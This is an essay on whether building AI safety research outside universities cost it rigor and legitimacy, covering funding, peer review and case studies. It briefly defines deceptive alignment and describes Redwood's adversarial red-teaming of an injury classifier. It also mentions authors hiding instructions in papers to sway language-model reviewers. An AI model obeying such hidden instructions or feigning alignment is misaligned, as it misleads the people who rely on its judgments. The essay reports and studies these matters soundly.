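# Did Building AI Safety Research Outside Universities Cost It Rigor and Legitimacy?

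## How AI safety research came to be done outside universities, and the two arguments about it

AI safety research is technical work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, especially highly capable ones. Its best-known part, alignment, aims to make systems pursue what people intend. Machine learning has its roots in universities, but AI safety developed mostly outside them, in small nonprofits and in "frontier labs", the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Much of the money came from donors close to effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort.

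Critics think AI safety research is less rigorous and has less legitimacy because it developed outside universities. A claim is rigorous if its author states it exactly and backs it with a proof, or with well-designed experiments and enough detail for others to check them. Legitimacy is outsiders' willingness to rely on a group's findings, and a group may lack it even when its findings are true. Defenders reply that between about 2019 and 2022 the labs and nonprofits did faster and more relevant work than universities could have done. The two sides are mostly arguing about the same dozen or so organizations.

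### The history in brief

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the oldest of these organizations, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000 without university backing. Many of today's prominent researchers credit his essays and his Harry Potter fan fiction with bringing them into the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Transformer is an online publication about AI whose main funder is also the largest EA-linked funder of AI safety. Yudkowsky also started LessWrong, a forum where researchers still post much of the field's work. Its offshoot, the Alignment Forum, restricts who may post.

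The next organization, the Future of Humanity Institute, was part of a university. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005, and Oxford closed it in 2024. Its most famous work, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, was philosophy, and few computer scientists took up the subject. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote alignment off as "very fringe".

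In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, made a serious attempt to draw academics in by opening a three-year grant programme for research on robust and beneficial AI. Elon Musk supplied most of the money, and Open Philanthropy, a young grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism (EA), supplied part of the rest. Open Philanthropy later became the field's largest EA-linked funder and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, reported in a May 2016 post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that many strong academics had applied. He also wrote that most of the organizations working on these risks had EA connections, that few of their people had much experience in mainstream AI research, and that researchers in the mainstream fields had little incentive to engage.

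In August 2016, Open Philanthropy tried to close that gap by recommending a grant of $5,555,550 over five years for UC Berkeley to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) under Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks (Open Philanthropy 2016). The other investigators and collaborators came from Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan. Open Philanthropy hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would secure the subject's place within machine learning, and it had the impression that successful efforts to build new fields very often included new academic centres. The grant came to about $1.1 million a year, while Russell thought CHAI could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later roughly $7 million a year.

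Seven months later, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a far bigger grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit lab little more than a year old, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, which would give it a part in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, rather than from the research it was funding. But it also argued that the few labs at the front of the field would probably be essential for creating a good environment for technical safety work, especially if industry gained ground on academia, and for making such work more legitimate. Open Philanthropy had now backed both a university centre and a lab within a year, and both times it hoped to make the subject respectable.

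The grant pages suggest that funding for universities mostly continued after that. Open Philanthropy described its 2017 grant for the Stanford professor Percy Liang and three graduate students as one of several it planned for top AI researchers, to train younger people, make technical progress and establish the field. Oxford and Berkeley received grants the same year (*Future of Humanity Institute — General Support*, 2017; *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*, 2017), and a small grant went to a nonprofit that existed partly to help CHAI (*Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*, 2017). Open Philanthropy was more hesitant about MIRI. When it first gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, staff had strong reservations about MIRI's agenda and found the technical quality of its research hard to judge. It later increased its support (Open Philanthropy, 2017) and then added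 to it again (Open Philanthropy, 2019).

| Date | Recipient | Home of the work | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2016 | CHAI, UC Berkeley | University | $5,555,550 over five years |
| Mar 2017 | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | University | $1,995,425 |
| Mar 2017 | OpenAI | Lab | $30,000,000 over three years |
| May 2017 | Percy Liang's group, Stanford | University | $1,337,600 over four years |
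| Jul 2017 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Nonprofit supporting CHAI | $403,890 |
| Oct 2017 | AI safety project, UC Berkeley | University | $1,450,016 over four years |
| Oct 2017 | MIRI | Nonprofit | $3,750,000 over three years |
| Feb 2019 | MIRI | Nonprofit | $2,652,500 over two years |
| Jan 2021 | CHAI, renewal | University | $11,955,246 over five years |

The OpenAI grant is nearly three times the combined $10.3 million of the four university grants from 2016 and 2017. It is the best evidence of a shift, but it is only one grant. Universities also continued to receive funding. Open Philanthropy renewed its support for CHAI to pay for more research and student training, roughly doubling the centre's yearly support from the funder. It also gave Liang's group a further $1.5 million and ran a fellowship for PhD students. Its 2021 draft call for alignment proposals offered up to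 $750,000 per proposal and was open to people in academia, in industry or working alone.

In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, the funder's own later account, Berger and Oehlsen list academic research among its main areas of focus in the early years, alongside policy institutions and talent pipelines (the routes by which newcomers learn to do research and later to supervise it). A funder has an interest in describing itself that way, but the grants support the description. Open Philanthropy made one very large grant to a lab while steadily funding university research. The table lists only some of the grants, though, and stops just as a new set of nonprofits was starting up, so a full count of the years after 2021 could look different.

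Meanwhile, DeepMind and OpenAI built safety teams, which for some years had a good deal of freedom. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he was "relatively well-insulated" from commercial pressure. In 2021 a group of OpenAI staff led by Dario and Daniela Amodei left and founded Anthropic. Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, in the same year. Redwood Research, also a nonprofit, began work in Berkeley. Dario Amodei and Christiano had both been technical advisors to Open Philanthropy at the time of the OpenAI grant. One of the Alignment Research Center's projects later became METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Training programmes also developed around these organisations, such as MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors.

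By the end of 2022, a person could learn alignment research, earn a salary doing it and publish it without ever dealing with a university.

### What "bypassing academia" means

Universities employ researchers and train newcomers, chiefly through the PhD. Their staff also do most of the peer review for journals and conferences, in which independent experts assess a paper before it is accepted. A researcher can use any of these without the others, so working "outside academia" can mean doing without a university job, academic publication, academic training, or some combination of them. Few people did without all three, and the argument gets muddled when the phrase covers every case.

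A MIRI researcher with no doctorate who writes for the Alignment Forum bypasses all three. Other cases are harder.

CHAI, for instance, bypasses none of them. Professors on a university payroll run it, it trains graduate students, and its members can publish through the usual conferences. Yet it owes its existence to EA money. Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not announce such a centre without substantial new funding, and knew of no other donor likely to provide it soon. The definition of research outside universities therefore must not depend on who funds it. The concern that a few donors set the field's agenda can apply to CHAI as much as to MIRI, and moving the work onto a campus does not remove it.

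A safety team at a frontier lab that publishes at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, bypasses universities only as employers. Its members may well have PhDs, and anonymous reviewers read its papers, but only those the lab submits. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an internal process in which policy, communications and legal staff scrutinized drafts, mostly for how they would look. A lab can therefore have a good record at NeurIPS while withholding whatever it prefers not to submit, so the venue test applies to individual papers and is weak evidence about the team as a whole.

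A PhD student who posts only on forums is the reverse case. A university employs and trains her, and an outsider would call her an academic, but no reviewer has checked her work. Preprints make the distinction even harder to draw. A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before peer review or without it, and nearly everyone in machine learning posts them. Posting one doesn't bypass peer review if the paper is later submitted to a conference.

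Separating the ways researchers bypass universities is useful because a reason for one seldom justifies the others. For example, a researcher who needs to look inside a frontier model may have to work for the company that owns it. But that is no reason to skip peer review afterward, unless her employer forbids publication, and it doesn't affect whether she should have done a PhD first.

AI safety research had only partly left universities, even judged by who employed the researchers. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Leech guessed that "maybe a third" of EA-linked safety work took place at universities. He counted as EA-linked the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI, the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, and independent researchers. He needed the figure only to avoid double counting in a model of something else, so the exact fraction deserves little weight.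 The share of work done by people with university training was probably higher. The field was also tiny. Leech found 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, and knew 37 of them to be working full-time.

### The critics' argument

Critics rarely set their case out in steps. Put that way, it runs:

1. Much AI safety work reached its readers without independent checking.
2. It therefore contained more error than it would have with such checking.
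3. The community closed in on itself, so that its authors, reviewers, funders and readers became largely the same people.
4. Outsiders trusted its findings less.
5. Fewer people learned to do the research and to supervise it.
6. Universities, with the same money at the same time, would have done better.

So bypassing academia cost the field rigor and legitimacy.

A forum post can be right, and reviewers let plenty of bad papers through, so a lack of peer review doesn't show that research is wrong. Critics need evidence that the work has more mistakes, or weaker experiments behind equally confident claims, than it would have had after review. Peer review is also only one sort of check. Another, arguably better, is independent replication, where people who took no part in a study repeat its central test. Much of this criticism would not apply to a field that skipped journals but replicated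 its results.

The insularity claim, that the field is a closed community, concerns who judges its work. Transformer describes funders and researchers who live and work in the same handful of buildings in a few cities, and argues that groupthink there can be mistaken for truth and a few ideas can take over the field's priorities. Peer review would not necessarily fix this, because if the reviewers came from the same circle, a paper could pass every formal check without being read by anyone hostile to its ideas.

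The critics' argument about trust works even if every result was sound. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, an EA Forum post that urges the community towards universities, concedes that academia is bureaucratic and slow and that its peer review is often poor, but argues that it is still how the world tells knowledge from quackery. A regulator who cannot judge an alignment paper will look at who wrote it and where it appeared. The post also argues that universities can train newcomers by offering a mentoring environment, and that a shortage of experienced researchers able to mentor may be the field's main bottleneck.

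The field's faults count against the choice to work outside universities only if the research would have gone better inside them. Suppose the field was error-prone, inbred and short of supervisors. If a university version would have had the same defects, or would have had fewer but done hardly any alignment research, then working outside universities did no harm on these counts. Most critics leave their premise about universities unstated, and so compare the actual field with an ideal one.

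An objector can also accept only some of the claims on the list. Someone who cares only about legitimacy needs the claims about trust and universities, but not the one about the error rate.

### The defenders' argument

The defence is shorter.

1. The models that mattered were inside companies.
2. Universities were slow, and mostly unwilling to take the subject up.
3. The work done in labs and nonprofits was therefore more useful than what universities would have produced.
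4. The costs to rigor and legitimacy were small, or the field could make them good later.

So going outside universities was the right choice, at least in 2019–2022.

The argument from models is partly about money and partly about access. Transformer reports that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do the computing, and hundreds of millions of dollars. Adam Gleave, who founded the nonprofit FAR.AI, told Transformer that academic computer science "is not structured to support that". Only the developer has full access to a closed model. But less than a decade earlier, a language model could be trained on a handful of GPUs, which an academic could afford, so the argument can't explain why MIRI started outside a university in 2000. For the early years, the defence rests entirely on universities having been unwilling.

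That second premise contains two complaints, one about pace and one about incentives. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". On incentives, one commenter replying to *The role of academia in AI Safety* argued that academics must publish, so they pick problems they can finish with current systems and avoid the hard core of alignment. The commenter said academia might solve the problem in a hundred years, but the world needs a solution in ten. Another suspected that a university with an endowed chair in AI safety would spend the money on its professors' existing work and mention AI safety in its press releases.

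Defenders who say the resulting work was more useful mean that it was more useful for controlling very capable AI. The example in that discussion is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations go on inside a neural network. The commenter credited a disproportionate share of its progress to Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic. This is compatible with the critics' claim about error, because research can be sloppier than the academic norm and still be more relevant. Much of the quarrel consists of critics talking about quality while defenders talk about relevance.

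The two arguments contradict each other about whether universities would have done this work, and done it well, if someone had paid for it. The critics' argument depends on the claim that they would have, which the defenders' argument requires to be false. This is the only claim on which neither side could concede anything and still keep its argument.

The defenders' last premise, that the damage is recoverable, is in tension with their sense of urgency. If very powerful AI may be ten years away, universities seem too slow. But building a reputation among outsiders and training a generation of supervisors are slow too, and a field that has done neither may not have ten years to catch up. A defender who expects powerful AI soon therefore can't rely much on the damage being recoverable, and has to show that it was small in the first place.

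## What peer review checks, and what took its place

Peer reviewers judge, among other things, whether a paper states its claims precisely and supports them well, but they do not certify that it is true. What AI safety research lost by going without peer review depends on how well reviewers do this job and who checked the work in their place.

### Rigor, clarity, legibility and truth

David Krueger, the professor who recalled academics writing alignment off as fringe, has argued about standards on LessWrong for years. *AI x-risk reduction* explained why he had chosen a university over industry. In a September 2022 follow-up, a year into a faculty job at Cambridge, he complained that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had no established standards of rigor like those of machine learning, so trends and personalities had too much influence on which research won praise. He thought work that met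 academic standards was worth much more, because mainstream researchers could build on it and because without such standards it was hard to tell whether anyone was making progress.

Krueger explained in the comments that by rigor he mostly meant formal definitions and proofs, or experiments that researchers describe, run and interpret well.

Rigor is different from clarity, legibility and truth. Suppose someone claims that larger language models deceive their users more often than smaller ones do. The claim is clear if readers understand what the author means. It is legible if they can also see the evidence and reasoning behind it, and so where to challenge it. The blogger Elizabeth, who checks the claims in nonfiction books, calls being easy to argue with a virtue separate from being correct. The claim is rigorous only if the author defines deceiving a user and runs a well-designed test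 that others could repeat. Even then it may be false, because the tested models might be unusual, and a vague hunch about the same thing might be true.

One of Krueger's critics wanted the forums to adopt a standard of clarity instead. Rigor is often a useful proxy for clarity, the critic argued, but a community should be careful about rewarding proxies. Demanding rigor also leads people to drop speculative ideas that they can't yet make precise, and nobody sees that loss when they look at the progress a rigorous field has made. Another commenter noted that plenty of books are clear and well argued without any proofs or experiments.

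Krueger replied that in AI it is hard to be very clear without being rigorous. People argue about whether a system is doing "optimization", for example, but the argument stays unclear until someone offers a formal definition or describes an experiment in detail, even an imaginary one. He also thought LessWrong had endorsed some arguments that were wrong because they depended on unstated assumptions, such as that AIs will be "rational agents". But he thought many of these arguments contained important intuitions, which technical work could rescue.

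The most useful suggestion, from a commenter, was that the standard should depend on the age of the idea. People with a really new idea can be loose about it, because they are sharing it to learn whether it is any good. Once there is a large literature and people are talking past each other, they should formalize the idea. The commenter put much of the writing on mesa-optimization, the worry that training could produce a model that pursues goals of its own, in that second category. This seems right, and it narrows the charge against the field. The field was wrong to keep arguing about half-formed ideas in the same loose terms for years, but not to post them on a forum in the first place.

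### Who checks, and what they can stop

A piece of safety research might go through conference or journal review, open comment on a forum, clearance by the author's employer, all three, or none.

| | Conference or journal review | Forum comment | Company clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Independent experts, usually unpaid | Whoever reads the post | Policy, communications and legal staff |
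| When | After the authors submit a finished paper | After the post is public | Before the work leaves the company |
| What they can see | The manuscript and whatever the authors attach | The post and the author's replies | The draft and the company's own interests |
| What they can block | A place in the conference or journal | Nothing | Publication in any form |

Conference reviewers work from the manuscript, so they seldom rerun the experiments and can't see runs the authors left out. They also judge papers on more than rigor. One researcher who agreed with Krueger about standards complained that machine-learning reviewers want a new algorithm and so undervalue careful tests of how existing systems fail. Such tests are a large part of safety research. Krueger answered that many senior people in machine learning also dislike the emphasis on new algorithms.

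Reviewers have lost much of their power to keep work from readers, because nearly everyone posts preprints. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told Transformer that by the time of a conference, people have usually seen its big papers on Twitter. Rejection now denies authors a credential more than an audience, but they still want the credential, so a reviewer can still make them define a term or run another experiment.

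Forum readers have no such power over an author, who can leave a post unchanged even after a damaging comment. They do respond quickly and in public, so anyone who finds the post can also find the objections. But nobody has to respond, and a fashionable post may attract dozens of comments while a difficult one attracts none. *An alignment journal coming soon* (MacKinlay and Riedel, 2026), which announces a new peer-reviewed venue, argues that coverage on both forums and preprint servers suffers when attention follows trends and hype.

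Company clearance is the only one of these checks that can stop work from appearing at all, and its reviewers aren't mainly looking for mistakes. Transformer reported that DeepMind and OpenAI began tightening limits on what staff could publish around 2022, as they turned their models into products. The former OpenAI employee who said the company's clearance process dealt mostly with optics also said it influenced which projects people would take on, since few want to spend time on a paper they may not be allowed to publish.

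A former OpenAI researcher also told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be faced a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. If so, the company's published record could mislead even if every paper in it was sound, because the staff who cleared papers were selecting them partly by conclusion, and an outside reviewer would have no way to notice. This is anonymous testimony about one company, and it doesn't show how many papers OpenAI held back. The timing also helps the defenders, because their case is about 2019 to 2022 and the clampdown came mostly at the end of that period or after it.

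### How reliable the missing check is

Safety researchers who skip peer review often say that it is close to a lottery. Machine-learning conferences have tested their own review processes, and the results partly support this claim.

In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the NeurIPS programme, gave about a tenth of the submissions to two committees that judged them independently. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Because conferences reject most papers, two committees can agree most of the time just by rejecting the same weak ones. Each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, and the other committee rejected about half of those. If both had picked a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed about 37% of the time, so the reviewers did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

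The organizers repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large. Two committees judged 882 papers and disagreed about 23% of them. Again, roughly half of the accepted papers would have changed if the organizers had rerun the process. Cortes and Lawrence also revisited the 2014 papers seven years later. Among the accepted ones, they found no correlation between the reviewers' scores and later citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at spotting poor papers but not good ones.

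These results undermine the idea that acceptance at NeurIPS is a mark of quality. They are weaker evidence about how well reviewers catch errors. Two reviewers can agree that a proof is correct but disagree about whether it matters, and the experiments counted that like any other disagreement. Nobody planted mistakes in the papers to see whether reviewers would catch them. A referee's report can also improve a paper even when the final decision is close to random. If reviewers are good at spotting poor papers, their screening would be the greatest loss to a field full of unreviewed posts.

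Peer review has probably become worse since then. Reviewing is compulsory, hard and unpaid, and Transformer reports that overworked academics increasingly hand it to ChatGPT. ICML, another leading conference, has condemned the practice in its ethics rules. It has also had to ban authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get a favourable review from a language model. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, ran it on some 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, a third big conference, and classed about 21% as entirely AI-written. High figures help Pangram sell its software and no detector is perfect, but the true figure would have to be far lower to be reassuring.

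AI-written reviews are a reason to doubt conferences today, but they don't excuse avoiding conferences in 2019, because OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022.

### Why researchers outside universities did not submit

Krueger returned to the subject in a 2023 LessWrong post that condensed several of his conversations with safety researchers outside academia. He had told them to write up their work properly and submit it to machine-learning venues. Transformer lists the three reasons they gave for not doing so: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

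Krueger had an answer to each. He argued that safety researchers couldn't know which strangers had useful expertise, and that mainstream researchers were becoming much more interested in safety. If they didn't know how to write papers, they could learn or hire someone. If nobody wanted to, the incentives were wrong, and funders should make grants conditional on legible results. He also suggested, more cynically, that not publishing protects researchers from competition, because newcomers have to come and ask them about their work, and no more skilled competitor arrives to show that it is bad. He said he wasn't accusing anyone of planning this.

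The moat argument is the weakest part of his case. Commenters pointed out that anyone can read a forum post for free, while many journals charge for access. Researchers who only post on a forum also risk losing credit for their ideas. One commenter suggested that people exaggerate the downsides of writing papers because the work is boring and frustrating.

The best reply to Krueger was that trying to publish takes time away from research. One commenter, a full-time alignment researcher whose work draws on neuroscience, thought that for some projects, getting into a machine-learning conference would cut the amount of real research by half or more, especially if the hope of acceptance changed what people chose to study. He had published no peer-reviewed papers on alignment in two years, but he talked to neuroscientists constantly. He was confident that far more of them knew his ideas than if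 he had spent the same hours on journal articles. Authors sometimes told him that he might be the first person outside their own circle and the referees to read their paper closely.

Another commenter, who writes for both journals and forums, thought this was the wrong calculation. Publication is a public good. The author does the work and other people get most of the benefit, so researchers who weigh only their own effort and reward will publish too little. They can make the opportunity-cost argument honestly and the field can still be worse off. The neuroscience enthusiast reasonably replied that academics have the opposite problem. They get jobs and grants for publications, so they split results into needless papers and oversell them. If funders paid only for papers, they might bring that habit into the field along with the rigor.

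A commenter who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong found the forum far superior because people discuss a post publicly and immediately, while experts discuss a journal article privately over months. That is true when the right experts are reading. Another commenter had shown LessWrong articles to people who work in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and assumed that journals had good reason not to publish the work. Others found so little mathematics or code in it that they couldn't even say it was wrong. This is only an anecdote, but it bears directly on the first reason Krueger's acquaintances gave. Researchers who talk only to people they already work with will not find out that nobody else can understand their writing.

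Several people in the discussion favoured turning the better posts into preprints as a compromise. A preprint is easier to cite and looks familiar to academics, and its author doesn't have to wait for a referee. One commenter who had helped convert two pieces of forum work said both needed substantial rewriting and expansion, but he thought the effort was clearly worthwhile. He also conceded that a preprint brings less feedback than a submission.

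### What one referee asked for

Referees' reports are usually confidential, so outsiders can rarely see how a journal's referees would judge research that grew out of online forums. One good exception is "Functional Decision Theory", a paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI on how a rational agent should choose.

In the standard puzzle, a very reliable predictor shows you two transparent boxes. The left one holds $1,000. The right one holds $1 million if she predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted you would take both. Suppose you can see the million. On causal decision theory, the most popular academic view, you should take both boxes because your choice can't change what is already in them. Yudkowsky and Soares think you should take only the right one. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, an agent should treat its decision as the output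 of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. If that function's output were "take both", the predictor would have foreseen it and left the right box empty.

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* contains most of the referee report he wrote on the paper for a philosophy journal. He works on decision theory and thinks some of the theory's recommendations are "insane". For example, he thinks that if you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, you should obviously pay. Under functional decision theory you should refuse, because people who are known to refuse seldom get blackmailed. He did not count this disagreement against publication, because neither side could prove its view from neutral premises and he is rarely convinced by the papers he reads in journals anyway. In his view, a publishable paper makes a significant point, is clear, places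 itself correctly in the existing literature and supports its main claims with coherent arguments, and this one met only the first of these standards.

Schwarz's main complaint was that Yudkowsky and Soares had defined their theory in two incompatible ways. In some passages they seemed to ask what would happen if the agent performed a certain act, and in others what would happen if the theory recommended that act. The blackmail case shows that these questions differ. Refusing to pay is supposed to be good because it makes blackmail less likely, so its value comes from situations in which no blackmail occurs. But an agent can refuse only if someone has blackmailed it, so supposing that it refuses rules those situations out. Schwarz told Yudkowsky and Soares to keep only the second definition and listed the passages they would have to change.

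The second definition requires supposing that a mathematical function has a different output for a given input than it actually does, which is mathematically impossible. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. If the theory had recommended taking both boxes, it would follow both that the right box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares had flagged this as an open question. Schwarz wanted them to say much more about it, since nobody can calculate what the theory recommends without an answer.

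Other requests were more routine. The authors claimed that they could easily adapt a well-known theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives a decision rule from simpler constraints on preference and belief. Schwarz found that their theory seemed to conflict with the theorem's first two conditions. The authors also kept saying that agents who follow their theory "outperform" others, but gave no measure of performance that their opponents would accept. They didn't mention Justin Fisher or David Gauthier, who had both proposed similar theories for similar reasons.

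Schwarz recommended heavy revision and resubmission, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already been through one round of revisions. Leading philosophy journals reject more than 95% of submissions. Schwarz thought the paper could have been published eventually, and he denied that its writers' status as outsiders had anything to do with the decision. This is the referee's own account, and a referee is not the best judge of his own impartiality, but the faults he lists are specific enough for any reader to check.

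A forum produced some of the same criticism. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, which an academic philosopher posted on LessWrong, contains the same objection about impossible suppositions and calls the theory "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note". It also makes arguments that Schwarz did not, including one about two calculators that are identical except that the second shows a minus sign wherever the first shows none, and vice versa. Whether they run the same algorithm depends on what the minus sign means to their users. If there is no deeper fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm, there is also no fact about whether the predictor is running *your* algorithm, and the theory needs there to be one.

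So open comment can be as deep as a referee's report, but it depended on luck. The philosopher wrote the critique because an acquaintance, Carl Shulman, suggested it. The philosopher also apologized for its sloppiness and missing references, and didn't expect to have time for the replies. The argument that followed was mostly about who was right. *A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, for instance, calls several of Schwarz's criticisms unfair or plainly wrong, and *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes a debate at an impasse, with each side holding on to its intuitions. Schwarz had asked for a single definition, a theorem with its conditions checked, and a paragraph on Fisher and Gauthier, all of which the authors could have supplied without changing their minds about anything. A forum reader can ask for these too, but only an editor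 can refuse to publish without them. Even an editor's power was limited here, because MIRI could publish on its own website.

A machine-learning conference would have been little help with such a paper, since these conferences have few suitable reviewers and prefer work that improves benchmark scores. MacKinlay and Riedel want their journal to fill this gap, starting with theoretical work on alignment. They plan to pay reviewers and name them. Each accepted paper would carry a short guide in which its reviewers explain who the paper is for, what it contributes and where to be careful. They hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, which would answer much of the complaint about speed. Philanthropists will fund the journal, and MacKinlay and Riedel admit that these funders will have some influence.

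When a reader asked whether the journal would accept very speculative philosophy, the editors replied cautiously that seeming even slightly soft could hurt a new technical journal, and that they would need someone able to judge such work. They invited readers to suggest papers that would justify including philosophy, and one reader named an earlier paper by Yudkowsky on decision theory.

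## Whether the unreviewed work contained more errors

Critics claim that AI safety research contained more mistakes than it would have if independent experts had checked it first. The direct test would be to count the errors in a large sample of forum posts and lab reports and in matched reviewed papers on similar topics. The evidence here includes only a handful of cases in which someone found and described a fault, and one very small survey. The cases can't show how common errors were, because they leave out the errors nobody noticed. But they do show what kind of fault got through and who found it, which helps in judging whether a referee would have caught it sooner.

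### Outside academics read MIRI's proofs

The closest thing to an experiment took place in 2016, when Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to give MIRI. Its staff found MIRI's mathematics hard to judge, so they organised a peer review. MIRI picked five recent results it considered especially good and, at Open Philanthropy's request, favoured work by its newer staff. Open Philanthropy then commissioned seven computer science professors and a graduate student, whose reviews covered four of the five results. Two of its technical advisors also read each of the four. A program officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and how it related to the safety of advanced AI.

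The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisors thought the results together amounted to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and that a supervised student would have got much further. If the advisors were right, lacking a supervisor at the start of a project hurt MIRI's researchers more than lacking a referee at the end.

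One of the academics found a serious gap in a proof in "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays". The paper describes an algorithm that forecasts a long series of outcomes when it may have to wait arbitrarily long to learn whether each forecast was right. Its main theorem is that, under certain conditions, the forecasts approach the best possible ones. The reviewer found several problems in a lemma the theorem depends on, and concluded that the proof as written did not establish the result.

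One problem was that the proof took a bound that holds for any fixed number and applied it to a random one. A random total may have only a small chance of reaching any given large number, but it always reaches itself, so the bound fails when the total is used as that number. Another problem was the proof's record of what was known at each step. The proof needed the expected score at each step to be zero given everything known up to then, but the record depended on the length of a sequence, which later outcomes helped to determine. The record could therefore contain information about the future.

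The reviewer suspected the authors could repair the proof with considerable effort. Soares (2016) conceded in his reply, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, that the proof was "a bit lax" and said a colleague had posted clarifications confirming the disputed steps. By MIRI's account, the theorem was true but the write-up was defective. The preprint had been public for about five months.

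Essentially the same process as peer review caught this fault, so peer review could have caught it too. But Open Philanthropy looked for reviewers with the right expertise, and for one paper it could find only one suitable outsider. A conference referee with many other papers to read might never have worked through the lemma.

The reviewers made mistakes too. The academic who found the gap also asked why the authors hadn't used the simplest standard method, which averages several forecasters' predictions and gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares pointed out that the paper contains an example designed to show how that method fails. He accepted other complaints, including one about unclear notation, and admitted that the authors "aren't natives to this subfield".

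Only one of the five results had appeared in a conference's proceedings, and its outside reviewer was the notable exception to the general verdict, judging that relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. Critics of the field would expect the refereed paper to be judged better, but a single paper is weak evidence. Ramana Kumar, one of its two authors, was a major contributor to the theorem-proving software the paper used, so his expertise may explain its quality better than the conference's refereeing does.

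The defenders' best evidence from this episode is the fifth result, on "logical induction", a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. MIRI hadn't written it up yet and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so no outside academic reviewed it in 2016. The next year a leading machine-learning researcher praised it so highly that Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI to $3.75 million over three years. In his comments on the reviews, Soares agreed that two of the papers were not very interesting on their own, but said they mattered because attempts to combine them had led to this result. So the academics may have judged each paper correctly and still underrated the research as a whole.

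One admiring review isn't conclusive, though. Open Philanthropy valued this researcher's opinion partly because the researcher was interested in AI safety, and on balance it remained sceptical that MIRI's work was useful.

### Redwood oversold a result that passed review

Redwood Research's injury classifier is a different case, because most of its numbers were right and the problem was what Redwood said about them. The team wanted to learn how to build AI systems that almost never fail catastrophically, and it used injuries to characters in fan fiction as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model was given three sentences of a story and generated a fourth, and a second model, the classifier, blocked the new sentence if it might involve an injury. Contractors then searched for sentences involving injuries that the classifier would let through. Redwood added these to the training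 data, retrained the classifier and had the contractors attack it again, a process called adversarial training.

Redwood Research announced in a May 2022 post that the method had made the classifier more robust. It described the work as progress towards techniques that might make "deceptive alignment" much less likely. A deceptively aligned model would behave well in training while pursuing other goals, then act on those goals once in use.

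The main evidence was that contractors with a tool that suggested word changes took 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. A reader asked in the comments whether the project had worked, arguing that the first doubling is probably the easiest to get and that the hope had been for an improvement of many orders of magnitude. A member of the team replied that the team had also hoped for more.

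Another reader objected to Redwood's claim that its tools reduced the effort of finding failures about 1,000-fold. Redwood had compared contractors who used the tools to fool the classifier with someone labelling 30,000 random examples to find a failure. The fair comparison is with contractors who try to fool it without the tools. Redwood ran that comparison too, and these contractors took 20 minutes on average against the original classifier, so the tools made contractors about one and a half times as fast.

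By September 2022 Redwood had added a note to the top of its post saying the tone was too positive for such weak results. It also published an account of what had gone wrong. Adversarial training had not lowered the failure rate on random stories. A team member had needed only about 40 minutes to find an example in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, which the classifier gave a 0.1% chance of describing an injury. The team also suspected the classifier had partly learned to recognise the contractors' style of attack, which would make it look more robust than it was.

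This work was reviewed. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) presented the same study in the main conference track at NeurIPS, as *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. Their paper is more careful than the blog post. They claim robustness only to the kinds of attack used in training, call the work exploratory and say that failures remained. Their results also show little change on ordinary stories, with the original and final classifiers each missing 2 of the 2,447 injurious examples in the test set.

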